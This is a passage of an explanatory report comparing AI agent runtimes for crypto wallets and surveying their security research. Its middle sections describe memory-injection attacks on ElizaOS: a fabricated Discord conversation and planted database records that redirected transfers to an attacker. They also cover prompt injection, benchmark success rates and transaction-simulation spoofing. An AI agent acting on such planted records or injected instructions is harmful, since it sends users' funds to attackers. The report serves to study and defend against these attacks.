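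Running several copies costs more. Olas estimates that a server costs about $2.30 a day, so four operators with a server each would pay $9.22 a day in total. It also estimates that a four-copy service making one simple contract call every five minutes would pay $3,000 a month in fees on Ethereum and $1.50 on Polygon, a cheaper blockchain. The Ethereum estimate doesn't match the stated gas price of 60 wei (a wei is a billionth of a gwei). At that price, the monthly fees would be far below one cent. If Olas meant 60 gwei, even the minimum fees for a month's 8,640 calls would be about 10.9 ETH, or nearly $22,000 with ETH at $2,000.

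Many Olas agents don't work this way. The Olas website distinguishes "decentralized" agents, which have several operators, from "sovereign" agents, which one operator runs on their own machine. Olas' *Introducing Pearl v1* describes an app in which individuals sign in with a Google or Apple account, pay by card and run agents through smart accounts. The number of parties that have to approve a payment therefore varies between Olas agents.

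Olas' *autonomy service*, a guide to the project's command-line tool, describes an optional recovery module that can transfer control of the joint account from the operators to the agent's owner. The module works only in the service's pre-registration phase, so apparently not while the copies are running.

### AIOS and Quine: a new kernel or the existing one

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and provides services to all other programs. AIOS, which Kai Mei and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives agents their own kernel. It appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025, according to the references in *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026). According to Zhang's *Agent libOS* (2026), AIOS covers scheduling, memory, storage, access control and resource support.

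A shared kernel helps when several agents use one language model. Suppose one agent is summarising a long report when another needs to repay a loan. If each manages its own model calls, neither can take the other's deadline into account. The kernel's scheduler can put the repayment first, and its memory manager can keep the two agents' contexts separate.

Ke (2026) argues in *Quine* that systems such as AIOS use the vocabulary of operating systems without enforcing the same separation. Their agents are typically objects or threads inside one program, so the separation between them depends on that program's code. The processor keeps separate programs apart, so a crash in one can't corrupt another's memory. Ke is promoting a rival design, but the distinction matters for agents with wallets because a bug in the shared program could expose every agent's key.

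Ke's own runtime, Quine, runs each agent as an ordinary Unix process, a running program with its own memory and identification number. The agent receives its task when it starts, reads its data through a separate channel, and reports success or failure with a number when it exits. The existing kernel schedules the agents and can limit each one's memory and processor time. An operator can stop an agent with the same command that stops any other program. Quine is about 5,700 lines of code.

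A Quine agent can start child agents, each with an empty context and part of the task. It can also restart itself when its context is nearly full. It first saves its progress in files or in small settings that survive the restart, then continues with the same task and process number. Anything unsaved is lost. In one trial, an agent with only eight turns had to search 1,000 files. It started ten children, which started 25 more. In another, agents had to find a particular passage in texts of up to 279,000 tokens, and one restarted itself nine times. Loading the whole text at once failed on five of eight samples, while Quine succeeded on all eight. Ke presents these runs as demonstrations that the design works, but they are too few to measure its reliability.

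Quine's agents have separate memory, but by default they share a file system, and each can run shell commands. If the operator stores a private key in a file that the agents' user account can open, any agent could read the key and sign with it. To prevent this, the operator would have to give the agents different user accounts or restrict which files each can see.

Ke also points out that Unix processes lack a way to undo an action while keeping what the agent learned from it. Restoring yesterday's files would also erase the agent's notes on why today's plan failed. The problem is worse on a blockchain, because restoring the files can't return a payment, and the agent might then pay again.

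### AgentLibOS: permission to act

Zhang's AgentLibOS is a library operating system, which provides operating-system services as code that another program loads. Its central rule is that new abilities don't give an agent new permissions. An agent might install a skill, write a new tool or start a child agent, but none of these gives it access to an existing resource it couldn't already use.

Each agent has an identity and a set of capabilities, which are records of what it may do to a particular resource. A capability can expire, work only a fixed number of times or require a person's approval. A child agent can receive the same capabilities as its parent or narrower ones, never wider. Before an action, the runtime checks that

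allowed = agent is active AND capability covers the action AND task permits it AND policy or a person approves AND budget remains AND the action uses a guarded function

All the conditions must hold, so a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability. A separate check labels data by sensitivity and blocks secrets from reaching recipients who lack clearance.

Zhang's prototype has no wallet, but a developer could probably add one, because the prototype can call registered outside services in JSON-RPC, the format that Ethereum nodes use. The developer could then give the loan agent a capability to repay its own loan but none to send tokens elsewhere. A malicious web page could still cause the model to attempt a transfer, but the runtime would block it. The page might also cause the agent to repay too early, which the capability would allow. The built-in budgets count resources such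 as model calls, bytes and processor time, not money, so the developer would have to add a spending limit.

The runtime records each action it is about to take before contacting an outside service. If the connection drops just after the agent sends a payment, the runtime marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't automatically resend the payment. A developer can add code that checks for a receipt to find out whether the payment went through, which would suit a blockchain well.

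Agents can also save checkpoints, snapshots they can resume from. Starting a copy from an old checkpoint doesn't bring back permissions the operator has since withdrawn, and restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo anything in the outside world. Ordinary memory objects lose their contents on restart unless a checkpoint or another special record includes them, so a developer who wants months of searchable memories needs to set up that storage separately.

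AgentLibOS links each action to the model call that led to it, the permission it used, any approval and the result. An auditor can use these links to trace a payment back to a decision, but an administrator with access to the database can alter them.

In Zhang's scripted safety tests, the full system completed all 33 tasks, and none of its 119 actions was unauthorised. A simpler runtime that asked for confirmation in the layer around each tool completed 31 tasks but allowed 20 unauthorised actions. The full system allowed two unauthorised actions when agents' memory areas were no longer separated, and one when child agents could keep wider permissions. These results support checking actions at the point where they take effect. But Zhang designed both the tests and the simplified systems used for comparison, and the tests didn't include an attacker trying to get around the rules.

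Another twelve runs used a real language model, and all passed. In three of them, the agent had to issue one partial refund on a simulated customer website, ignore a planted instruction and avoid repeating the refund after a restart. The twelve runs averaged about 16 model calls and 320,000 input tokens.

Another experiment bears on ElizaOS's filter, which shows the model only the most relevant actions. Zhang compared giving the model all the tool descriptions at once with revealing them as needed, in 15 pairs of runs:

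| Average per run | All tools at once | Tools as needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 104,238 | 71,246 |
| Output tokens | 6,797 | 10,109 |
| Model calls | 3.67 | 6.60 |
| Fully correct runs (total) | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Gradually revealing tools to the agent reduced the input by about a third but required 80 percent more calls, which could make an agent slower to react to a price change. Zhang didn't measure how much time the permission checks and record-keeping add.

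### Does "operating system" describe ElizaOS?

The table compares the designs on the six functions. The Olas column describes a service with several operators.

| Function | ElizaOS | Olas | AIOS | Quine | AgentLibOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Timed triggers and a repeating loop | Fixed steps that the copies take together | Shared scheduler for agents | Unix kernel | Worker pool with budgets |
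| Separation | Plugins share one program; users can share a memory store | Copies can run on different operators' machines | Usually software boundaries in one program, according to Ke | Separate process memory; shared files by default | Separate memory areas, enforced by the runtime |
| Permissions | Optional signing limits and approvals | Joint signatures | Access control in the kernel | Unix user and file permissions | Capabilities checked at each action |
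| Storage | Searchable database of memories | Shared state with a short history | Memory and storage services | Files | Durable records; memory contents need checkpoints |
| Recovery | Can restart with an empty database after some kinds of damage | Replacement keeper; needs enough working copies | None in Zhang's summary | Agent resumes from what it saved | Checkpoints; no automatic repeat of uncertain actions |
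| Audit | Optional log on the operator's machine | Public transactions; private history deleted | None in Zhang's summary | Session recordings | Linked record of each action |

ElizaOS does well on scheduling and storage but is weakest at keeping users' data separate. Linux normally stops one user from opening another's private files without permission, even if the program being used doesn't check permissions itself. In ElizaOS, a search without a room or user label may return anybody's records, a gap the developers were still closing in February 2026.

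elizaOS now distributes versions of Linux and Android whose kernels can keep the agent apart from other programs. But when two customers talk to the same agent, the kernel can't tell their memories apart, because both sets are inside one program.

Shared memory also matters more for an agent than for a filing system, because an agent's records affect what it does next. In their survey *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) define an always-on agent as one whose records from earlier sessions influence its later behaviour, even if it does not run continuously. They ask six things about each record: what gives it authority, who may use it, whether it can change, where it came from, whether its effects can be reversed, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a commitment to act.

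When ElizaOS stores the record "never hold more than 5 ETH", it also stores the author, room and time, which cover the record's origin and part of its scope. A similarity search doesn't establish whether the author had the right to limit the wallet. This gap extends beyond ElizaOS. Across 435 works, Ding and colleagues found more attention to accumulating and retrieving records than to governing, repairing or deleting them, though they present the collection as a map of the field, not a complete count.

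In ElizaOS's defence, its developers set out to make a simple runtime that others could extend and connect to blockchains. A small core with plugins suits that aim, and mandatory permission checks would make each plugin harder to write. Strict separation would also rule out agents that some operators want, such as a community assistant that remembers what everyone in a channel has said. Operating systems haven't always had these protections either. MS-DOS, which ran on most personal computers in the 1980s, had no user accounts and didn't protect one program's memory from another.

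This is a fair defence of the software but a weaker one of its name. An MS-DOS computer usually had one user and often no network connection, whereas an ElizaOS agent may take messages from thousands of strangers while holding a key to other people's money. Readers today could reasonably assume that an "operating system" isolates those users from one another, so "extensible agent runtime" would be a more accurate name.

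An operator can add much of the missing separation without waiting for a new version by running a separate copy of ElizaOS for each customer, under its own user account, with its own database and key. A false record in one customer's database then can't reach another customer's agent, but this setup uses more memory, and the copies can't learn from each other's conversations.

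## False memories planted in ElizaOS agents

An agent that reloads old records into its context can act on a false one long after an attacker wrote it. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on ElizaOS in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*. They posted a message to an agent on Discord, and the agent later redirected a transfer that a different user requested on X. They also built a benchmark to measure how often such attacks succeed and which defences help.

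### Which part of the context the attacker changes

Patlan and colleagues write the context as

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is the user's prompt, d is outside data such as web pages and replies on social media, k is fixed knowledge, and h is the history of earlier interactions. Given c, the model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions, and the agent carries out the most probable one. An attacker inserts some text, δ, into one part of c to make an action that the owner would not permit the most probable.

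| Attack | Altered context | How the text gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | (p + δ, d, k, h) | The attacker writes to the agent as a user |
| Indirect prompt injection | (p, d + δ, k, h) | The agent reads a page, reply or data feed that the attacker controls |
| Memory injection | (p, d, k, h + δ) | The runtime retrieves a false record from the agent's memory |

In a prompt injection, the model treats an outsider's text as an instruction, and that text must be in the model's current input. A memory injection plants false records in the agent's persistent memory, where they can take effect long after the attacker has left. An attacker with write access to the database can plant a record directly. An attacker without write access can send the agent a message, which the runtime then stores. ElizaOS adds even requests that the agent refuses to the stored history, h.

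### The demonstrations

Patlan and colleagues first connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account, gave it an Ethereum wallet and had it post and answer replies. One reply asked it to transfer 0.001 ETH, and it did, on a test network whose currency is worthless and then on the main Ethereum network. No safeguard blocked the real transfer, which was worth about $2 with ETH at $2,000.

A simple defence stopped this attack. The researchers put all text from X between markers and instructed the model to treat it as data, not as instructions. But neither this nor any other prompt-based defence on X blocked the request if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. That transfer was in the shared history, so the stranger's request resembled something the agent had already done properly.

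The researchers then fabricated the history by sending the agent a long Discord message that imitated the format of its stored conversations. The message had invented exchanges in the middle and a question about flowers at the end. The agent answered only the question, but the runtime stored the whole message. When another user later requested a transfer on X, the runtime retrieved the invented exchanges and the agent sent the funds to the attacker's address. The attack crossed platforms because the Discord and X clients shared one memory.

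In another test, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into the database of an agent that handled transfers on Cosmos, a different blockchain. The user named a recipient, but the agent paid the attacker instead. The attack requires access to the database, but many ElizaOS agents keep theirs with online storage services, which attackers sometimes break into.

Both memory attacks took place on test networks, so only the reply on X moved real money. The demonstrations show that the attacks could work on ElizaOS as it was in early 2025, but they don't measure how often the attacks would succeed.

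### Why hiding the private key did not help

ElizaOS kept private keys away from the model. The model named an action, and the wallet plugin, which held the key, signed the transaction. Patlan and colleagues tested this separation and found that an attacker could not get the model to reveal the key, because the model did not have access to it.

The attacker didn't need the key, though, because the model still controlled when to call the wallet and which recipient to name, and the plugin signed whatever it received. No independent check compared the transfer with what the owner wanted. ElizaOS's trust score could not serve as that check because it doesn't assess where a payment goes.

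ElizaOS creator Shaw Walters responded that proper access control mitigates the risk, while Patlan maintained that the attack can counteract role-based defences, according to HEAL Security's *New attack can steal cryptocurrency by planting false memories in AI chatbots*, a summary of an Ars Technica report. Whether access control helps depends on the attack. If only the owner may request transfers, a stranger's reply on X cannot trigger one. But that rule would not have stopped the redirected transfer, because the person requesting the transfer could have been the owner, and the false record changed where the money went.

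### Measuring the attacks with CrAIBench

To measure success rates, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks based on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection. It has three environments:

| Environment | Actions | Multi-step tasks | Attacks on these | Single-step tasks | Attacks on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: transfers, staking, moving assets between blockchains | 9 | 25 | 50 | 7 | 14 |
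| Trading: orders and swaps | 13 | 78 | 390 | 16 | 80 |
| DAO/NFT: votes in on-chain organisations, unique digital items | 11 | 32 | 124 | 8 | 27 |
| Total | 33 | 135 | 564 | 31 | 121 |

In one task, the user wants to withdraw the same amount of ETH they last staked (locked up to earn rewards), so the agent has to find that amount before acting. The attacks are designed to change a detail such as the token or the vote, trigger a different action, or repeat the user's request with altered details. They are blunt in the Chain environment and most manipulative in the DAO/NFT environment.

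The benchmark has three measures. Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is meant to be the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the user wanted, without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

The researchers also compared three system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. The default prompt gave no specific security advice. The "secure" prompt warned the model about risky instructions in memory and tool results, and the "confirmation" prompt instructed it to get the user's explicit consent before any transaction. With all three, retrieved text was enclosed in markers.

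Of the four models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted best. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse. Pooling the three environments gives these results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the multi-step tasks:

| System prompt | Benign utility | Prompt injection success | Memory injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 93.3% | 1.8% | 75.4% |
| Secure | 93.3% | 1.2% | 50.5% |
| Confirmation | 74.8% | 1.1% | 39.5% |
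| Average | 87.2% | 1.4% | 55.1% |

Memory injection succeeded 55.1 percent of the time against the most advanced reasoning model in the study, while prompt injection almost never worked. Better prompts reduced memory injection's success rate but left it far above zero. The confirmation prompt cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 90 percent to 19 percent, so many of the attacks it appeared to block may have failed only because the agent stopped before doing anything.

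The comparison probably overstates the gap between the two attacks. The prompt injections arrived in tool results, which developers train models to trust less, while the false memories arrived alongside the user's own request. The prompt injections also came in a conspicuous wrapper that claimed to be an important message from the user, while the false memories had only a neutral introduction. Patlan and colleagues chose the wrapper because it had worked best in AgentDojo's tests, but a newer model may recognise it easily.

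CrAIBench also places the false record in the context from the start. On a live agent, the runtime would have to store the record and later retrieve it, and either step can fail. The 55.1 percent success rate therefore applies only once the record is in the context.

### Retraining the model

Patlan and colleagues had much better results when they trained a model to resist the attacks. They further trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. On the single-step tasks, the number of successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 (85.1 percent) to two (1.7 percent), and utility under attack rose from 44.6 percent to 85.1 percent. Without attacks, the retrained model completed 87.1 percent of the tasks, slightly more than before.

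The two figures for the original model add up to more than 100 percent, so the utility measure must include some runs in which the agent did what both the user and the attacker wanted, although the stated definition excludes them. The fall in attack success is therefore the more informative result.

This is a large fall, but the test conditions were easy. Each task took a single step, whereas a real agent might read a file, check a price and then trade, with a chance to go wrong at each stage. The test attacks also resembled the training examples, since both planted false memories in blockchain requests. An attacker who knew about the training could look for wording that it didn't cover. An operator who switches to a new model would have to repeat the training.

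### Newer agents and models

The models in these tests are old, but newer ones show the same gap between prompt injection and memory injection. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked office assistants by email and calendar invitation. A typical message falsely reported that a colleague had a new address. They tested five memory systems with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On average, the assistants stored about 98 percent of the planted texts and later acted on about 60 percent. A standard prompt injection from AgentDojo nearly always failed against three of the memory systems and succeeded at most 22 percent of the time against a fourth. But it succeeded 92 percent of the time against the fifth, ExpeL, which stores past sequences of actions for the agent to imitate.

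The runtime can matter as much as the model. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, ran two personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model:

| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that wrote a false memory | 34% | 67% |
| Written memories that affected a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Attacks that achieved both (average over attack types) | about 5% | about 43% |

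HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. ElizaOS handles messages more like HERMES, so its agents may be among the easier ones to poison, though Dash and colleagues did not test them.

### Screening records for suspicious text

A runtime could inspect each record before storing it and reject anything that looks like an attack. This works against explicit commands, but a false memory can be written as a plain statement. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injections, it caught 85 percent of their bluntly worded texts and only 6 percent of the polite ones.

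Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, went further and used only ordinary sentences with wrong facts, such as an incorrect number of playlists. A four-stage screen rejected none of the 360 false records. These made up 1.2 percent of the memory, yet the share of questions the system answered correctly fell from 85 to 30 percent. A better screen would not easily fix this, because detecting a wrong answer requires having the right one to compare it with. Wallet addresses are especially hard to screen, since an attacker's and a supplier's are both strings of 40 hexadecimal digits.

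Screens can work better if they also consider a record's source. Torres and colleagues had a language model score each candidate record on factors such as who sent it, whether it contradicted other records and whether it could redirect a message. A second check reviewed the records when the assistant retrieved them. The strictest version reduced average attack success to below 12 percent on three models and to 20 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss of usefulness.

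Those attackers did not know about the checks, however. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), a language model received the list of warning signs that a different filter looked for and reworded its false records to avoid them. Its first batch of attempts got past the filter on all three models tested, and the filter then protected them no better than no filter at all. A filter that infers trust from wording has a similar weakness, because *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that confident-sounding falsehoods score well.

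### Recording where each memory came from

A runtime usually can't determine whether a statement is true, but it can record where each statement came from and restrict the use of those from outsiders. This would defeat the imitation trick on Discord, because the runtime would label the invented exchanges as a message from a stranger's account, however closely they resembled the agent's own history. ElizaOS's records already contain much of the necessary information.

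The label can be advice to the model or a rule in the code. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, compared the two on six models in November 2026. Each model acted as an office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports over 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items in the documents it read. In the enforced version, the runtime blocked any action based on an outsider's record unless the user confirmed it. The table gives the share of planted items that led to a wrong action:

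| Model | No defence | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Current models still have this weakness when they receive records without a source, though the degree varies enormously. Much of the variation came from what the models chose to save. Llama saved something from every planted document, while Claude Haiku 5.5 saved almost nothing. Such selectivity would help less in ElizaOS, which stores incoming messages without having the model choose what to save.

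Labels alone made four of the models nearly immune to these attacks, a much better result than Patlan and colleagues got from warnings in the system prompt. The argument for enforcement is that an operator can't assume the next model will follow the labels too. Llama's remaining 5 percent came entirely from the simulated user, who approved one in ten bad requests. When the user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15 percent.

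Even without an attack, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the assistants completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89 and 100 percent to 86 percent for every model. Each genuine fact from outside, such as a supplier's new account number, required one exchange with the user, after which the runtime treated it as the user's own statement. An agent that pays 15 suppliers every month would therefore ask 15 times in total. That seems like little extra work to protect payments that nobody can reverse.

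Motwani's planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. The runtime also looked up memories by exact topic, while ElizaOS searches by similarity, which gives an attacker more ways to get a planted memory retrieved. The near-zero results are good evidence for the mechanism but don't predict how a live trading agent would fare.

When a runtime summarises old records, it can also lose track of their sources, so that a stranger's claim looks like something the user said. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by having the platform track each record's source separately from its text. If a summary instead takes the lowest trust level of its parts, the user's own statements become untrusted when they are summarised with a stranger's. This happened in Motwani's labels-only version, where about half of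 Gemini's questions to the user concerned details the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted records apart solved the problem. ElizaOS's sample code for summarising old messages would need the same separation.

Using provenance only to rank search results works less well. Karunanidhi's system adds up several scores for each record. Similarity to the question contributes up to 0.45, and in the stronger setting an outside source costs 0.245. Suppose an outsider's record has a similarity of 0.9 and a barely relevant trusted record has 0.4. With everything else equal, their scores are

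outsider: 0.45 × 0.9 − 0.245 = 0.16

trusted: 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18

The barely relevant record ranks higher. This stronger setting protected the system when outsiders supplied little of value, but when the correct answers came from outsiders, the system answered only 4 percent of questions correctly. The original, weaker setting made no measurable difference to the attack. A rule about which records may trigger a payment avoids this dilemma, because the agent can still read an outsider's record and use it for harmless purposes.

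Such a rule can also be fast. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tests one that permanently ties each record's authority to its origin, even after the record is summarized. In tests on eight models, no attack succeeded and the agents could still perform every legitimate action. The check took about a millionth of a second, while asking a language model to judge the record took about two seconds.

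Provenance also helps after an attack. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Source labels reduced the share of saved items that stayed in memory from between 67 and 93 percent to zero. Without the labels, nothing connected the agent's notes to the withdrawn documents.

### Separating users' memories

The Discord attack depended on one user's message entering another user's context. Patlan and colleagues called for strict isolation, which would have blocked the attack but also removes some of the benefit of shared memory. Later designs are more selective. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) attaches a visibility rule to each memory item, and cites evidence that information can leak between users even when nobody attacks. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) lets agents share experience of how to do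 a task but keeps each user's preferences separate. On a blockchain, agents could share "check the token's decimals before a transfer" but should keep the address of a user's supplier with that user.

Separation does not protect a user's own agent from false information it reads, such as the emails in Torres and colleagues' tests, or protect the database from whoever runs the machine. A secure enclave can prevent the machine's owner from editing the memory inside it, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a malicious owner could restart the enclave and feed it different inputs, which would split the memory into inconsistent versions. An enclave would also store a false message from Discord.

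### Checks outside the model

All of these defences try to keep the model from making a bad decision. An alternative is to assume that it sometimes will, and to check the transaction. Patlan and colleagues suggested a fixed list of approved recipients, or confirmation through a separate channel such as the owner's phone. They were wary of both, because a list is a nuisance for anyone who often pays new addresses, an attacker might edit it, and confirming every payment defeats the purpose of automation.

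Later results support such checks more strongly. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) built a guard that holds the key and examines each transaction's effects before signing. A smart account then enforces limits on the outcome. The guard refused all 20 attempts to pay an attacker's address instead of the proper recipient, including ten that used a lookalike address. Overall, it prevented harm in 131 of 140 scripted attacks and allowed 117 of 120 legitimate transactions. On a smaller set of scenarios, it prevented 93 percent of the attacks, compared with 58 percent for a language model that reviewed the transactions.

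The guard works the same way whether a false memory, a web page or a simple mistake misled the agent, but it can enforce only the rules the owner has written down. The nine attacks that got through drained a little money in each trade, within the permitted loss, until they reached a budget of $5,000. The guard also wouldn't stop a false memory that changed the agent's vote or led it to buy the wrong permitted token at a fair price. Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the percentages may not hold against real attackers.

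A small trial by Ghosh suggests that a guard is still useful with a strong model. Claude Opus 5.5 operated a wallet in six tasks that contained prompt injections. It avoided the harmful action in five. In the other, it proposed a deposit to a fake service for moving assets between blockchains, and the guard refused to sign.

Code outside the model can also check particular memories. For example, an agent with a false record that it has already verified a recipient might skip the verification. Rahman and Kim keep a separate log that only the code that carries out the agent's actions can write to, and the agent may skip a safety step only if the log shows that the step took place. This stopped every attack in their tests without blocking legitimate work. However, the models they tested were old, and the method protects only the decisions that a developer connects to it.

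For payments, the blockchain can serve as such a log. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) recommends regularly comparing an agent's memories with on-chain records. This would expose an invented payment, because no matching transaction would exist. However, the comparison can't establish who owns an address. If an attacker has already tricked the agent into making one payment, the agent's memory of paying that address will match the blockchain.

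## ChainClaw: reacting to events and testing transactions before sending them

Ghosh's signing guard sits between an existing agent and its key. *ChainClaw* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts similar checks inside the runtime. It adds parts to OpenClaw, an open-source runtime for general-purpose agents, that watch a blockchain, test transactions before signing and follow them after sending.

Their August paper argues that general-purpose runtimes have three gaps. The reactivity gap is that they mostly respond to a user's messages, but prices move while nobody is talking to the agent. The irreversibility gap is that they try to repair and retry failed actions, which works for a file edit but not for a payment. The observability gap is that the model reasons from its context, while balances, token permissions and the result of the last transaction are on the blockchain and may have changed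 since the runtime last checked.

The criticism of OpenClaw's reactivity is a little unfair. OpenClaw's *Automation* lists scheduled jobs and webhooks, so an outside service can already wake the agent. But the default is slow, since a new installation runs one "proactive check" every 30 minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*.

### Events compared with polling

*The Agent Board* (2026), a proposal for coordinating long-running agents, points out that an agent that polls, or checks at fixed intervals, notices a change after half an interval on average. With OpenClaw's default interval of 30 minutes, the average delay is 15 minutes, or about 75 Ethereum blocks. Liquidators are much faster. *Liquidations* (2020) found that on Compound, another lending service, they took about 60 percent of all liquidated collateral in the same block it became available, and 85 percent within two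 blocks.

An agent that wakes when a loan's health factor drops below 1 is therefore probably too late, even if it wakes instantly. It needs an earlier trigger, such as a health factor of 1.1. The loan in the earlier example, with 10 ETH of collateral and $12,000 of debt, reaches 1.1 when ETH falls to $1,650. If the price then falls by $10 a minute, the agent has 15 minutes before liquidation at $1,500. OpenClaw's default of checking every half hour would miss that window about half the time. Checking every minute, the shortest interval in ElizaOS, would leave at least 14 minutes to act. Speed is therefore a good argument against OpenClaw's default interval, but a weak one against polling in general.

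Cost is a better argument. Waiting for time T with an interval p takes

checks = T ÷ p

and each check is a full turn of the language model. Waiting for an event takes two turns however long the wait, one to set up the watch and one to resume. If the loan needs attention once in 30 days, half-hourly polling takes 1,440 turns. In April 2026, OpenClaw put a check that includes the whole conversation history at about 100,000 tokens, which would come to 144 million tokens for the month. A check in a fresh session took 2,000 to 5,000, or between 3 and 7 million a month.

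Most of this saving comes from not running the model for routine checks, so a script can achieve most of it too. The script could read the health factor at every block and run the model only when the factor is below 1.1. *HiMe* (2026) tested this approach in an agent that monitors health data from wearable devices. The model wrote a statistical condition that takes little compute to check, and ordinary code checked it continuously. This used 49 to 121 times fewer tokens than running the full analysis on a schedule. The share of planted anomalies detected rose with the two smaller models, from 69 to 89 percent for one of them, but fell with the two larger ones, from 57 to 43 percent and from 58 to 52 percent. These rates cover only cases in which the condition was met, so they apparently leave out anomalies that didn't trigger it.

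*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), a study of how agents coordinate through a blockchain, warns that a malicious contract can emit fake events to lure agents into wasted transactions. A genuine event can also disappear if the network drops its block. Waiting for several more blocks guards against this but slows the agent's reaction.

For a loan, the developer also has to choose the right event. Aave's lending contract emits no event when the collateral merely loses value, so the developer has to watch the price oracle. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) notes that any oracle update can immediately expose a loan to liquidation.

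### From a signal to a plan

ChainClaw's orchestration layer accepts messages from users and signals from the blockchain. It tracks the current state of the network, the wallet, the relevant contracts and the agent's own pending transactions, and changes in that state produce the signals. The layer converts these signals to one format, removes duplicates (several nodes may report the same thing) and ranks them by urgency and impact.

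To keep the agent from being overloaded, a circuit breaker holds back excess signals until the load falls. However, signals are most likely to surge during a market crash, when a loan also most needs attention. An operator would want urgent signals to bypass the breaker, but Wei and colleagues don't specify whether they do.

A planner then breaks the task into steps, and a consistency module checks the plan. It looks for missing fields and steps in the wrong order, and compares the plan with the blockchain and with records of earlier previews, refusals and results. This comparison should catch, for example, a planned token approval that has already gone through. The module lets the task proceed, sends it back for a new plan, has the runtime retry it, or ends it.

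### Testing a transaction

In the intelligence layer, the language model uses live blockchain data and a small library of background knowledge to propose an action. It has no access to the private key, and every proposal has to go through simulation.

To simulate a transaction, a node runs it on a temporary copy of the blockchain's state, reports the result and discards the copy. One standard request for this, Ethereum's *eth_simulateV1*, can run several calls in a row, each building on the last, so a runtime can test a token approval together with the repayment that depends on it. The caller can also change the starting conditions, such as an account's balance. According to Base's *eth_simulateV1*, the caller chooses which block to start from, and the simulation neither broadcasts anything nor changes the blockchain. By default, the Ethereum version skips some checks that a real transaction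 must pass, so it is safer for a runtime to switch them on.

ChainClaw's simulation stage labels each action as read-only or state-changing and scores it for warning signs, such as an abnormal frequency of transactions. Further signs can raise the score but never lower it. The stage then reports the risks, side effects and any missing data. If the result is unsafe, the model goes back to find another plan.

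Otherwise, the report goes to the action guard. Fixed rules reject forbidden actions, and then a language model reviews the less obvious cases, considering the address's history, market conditions and whether the action fits the stated intent. The user then gets either the reason for a refusal or, if the guard approves, a preview of what the transaction will do and its estimated fee.

### Why the real outcome can differ

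A simulation shows what a transaction would do in one block, but the actual transaction runs in a later one. *TxT* (2023), a testing framework for Ethereum, confirmed that a transaction can take a different path through a contract's code than an identical earlier test did.

Thieves have exploited this delay. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a phishing site that offered a user ETH to claim. The wallet's simulation showed a tiny incoming payment. The attackers then changed the contract's state, the victim signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction emptied the wallet of 143.45 ETH, worth about $460,000. The victim was a person, but an agent relying on the same simulation would have seen the same misleading result.

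Other traders can also act between a transaction's simulation and its execution. *WalletProbe* (2025) examined 39 browser extensions for wallets and transaction security, and found that all ten with a simulator were exposed to transactions that ran earlier in the same block. In Ghosh's tests, a simulated trader who exploited this took between $13,300 and $32,300 from each unprotected swap.

Finally, a contract can behave differently when it detects a simulation. The wallets MetaMask and Rabby simulated transactions with a gas price of zero, so a contract could pay the user when the price was zero and take the user's assets otherwise. *WalletProbe* found 26 contracts from 2024 in which external calls or transfers depended on values like the gas price. After its disclosure, both wallets stopped showing simulation results for such transactions. Randomness can also make the real result differ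 from the simulation, since a contract may draw a different number when the transaction runs for real (Persson, 2024, *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*).

To measure the problem, Ghosh scripted 50 attacks in which the blockchain changed after the check. A guard that used simulation alone missed all 50, and a fixed list of approved contracts and recipients missed 40. A clean simulation could also weaken a language model's review of transactions. The model approved two of five trades through a contract that the attacker was about to alter when it had no simulation, but all five when it had a clean one. ChainClaw's guard also gives a simulation report to a language model, so it may have the same weakness.

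Ghosh's remedy is to send the expected result along with the transaction. The smart account records its balances, runs the calls, and reverts everything if the outcome is too poor. For assets coming in, the rule is

minimum received = (1 − tolerance) × simulated amount

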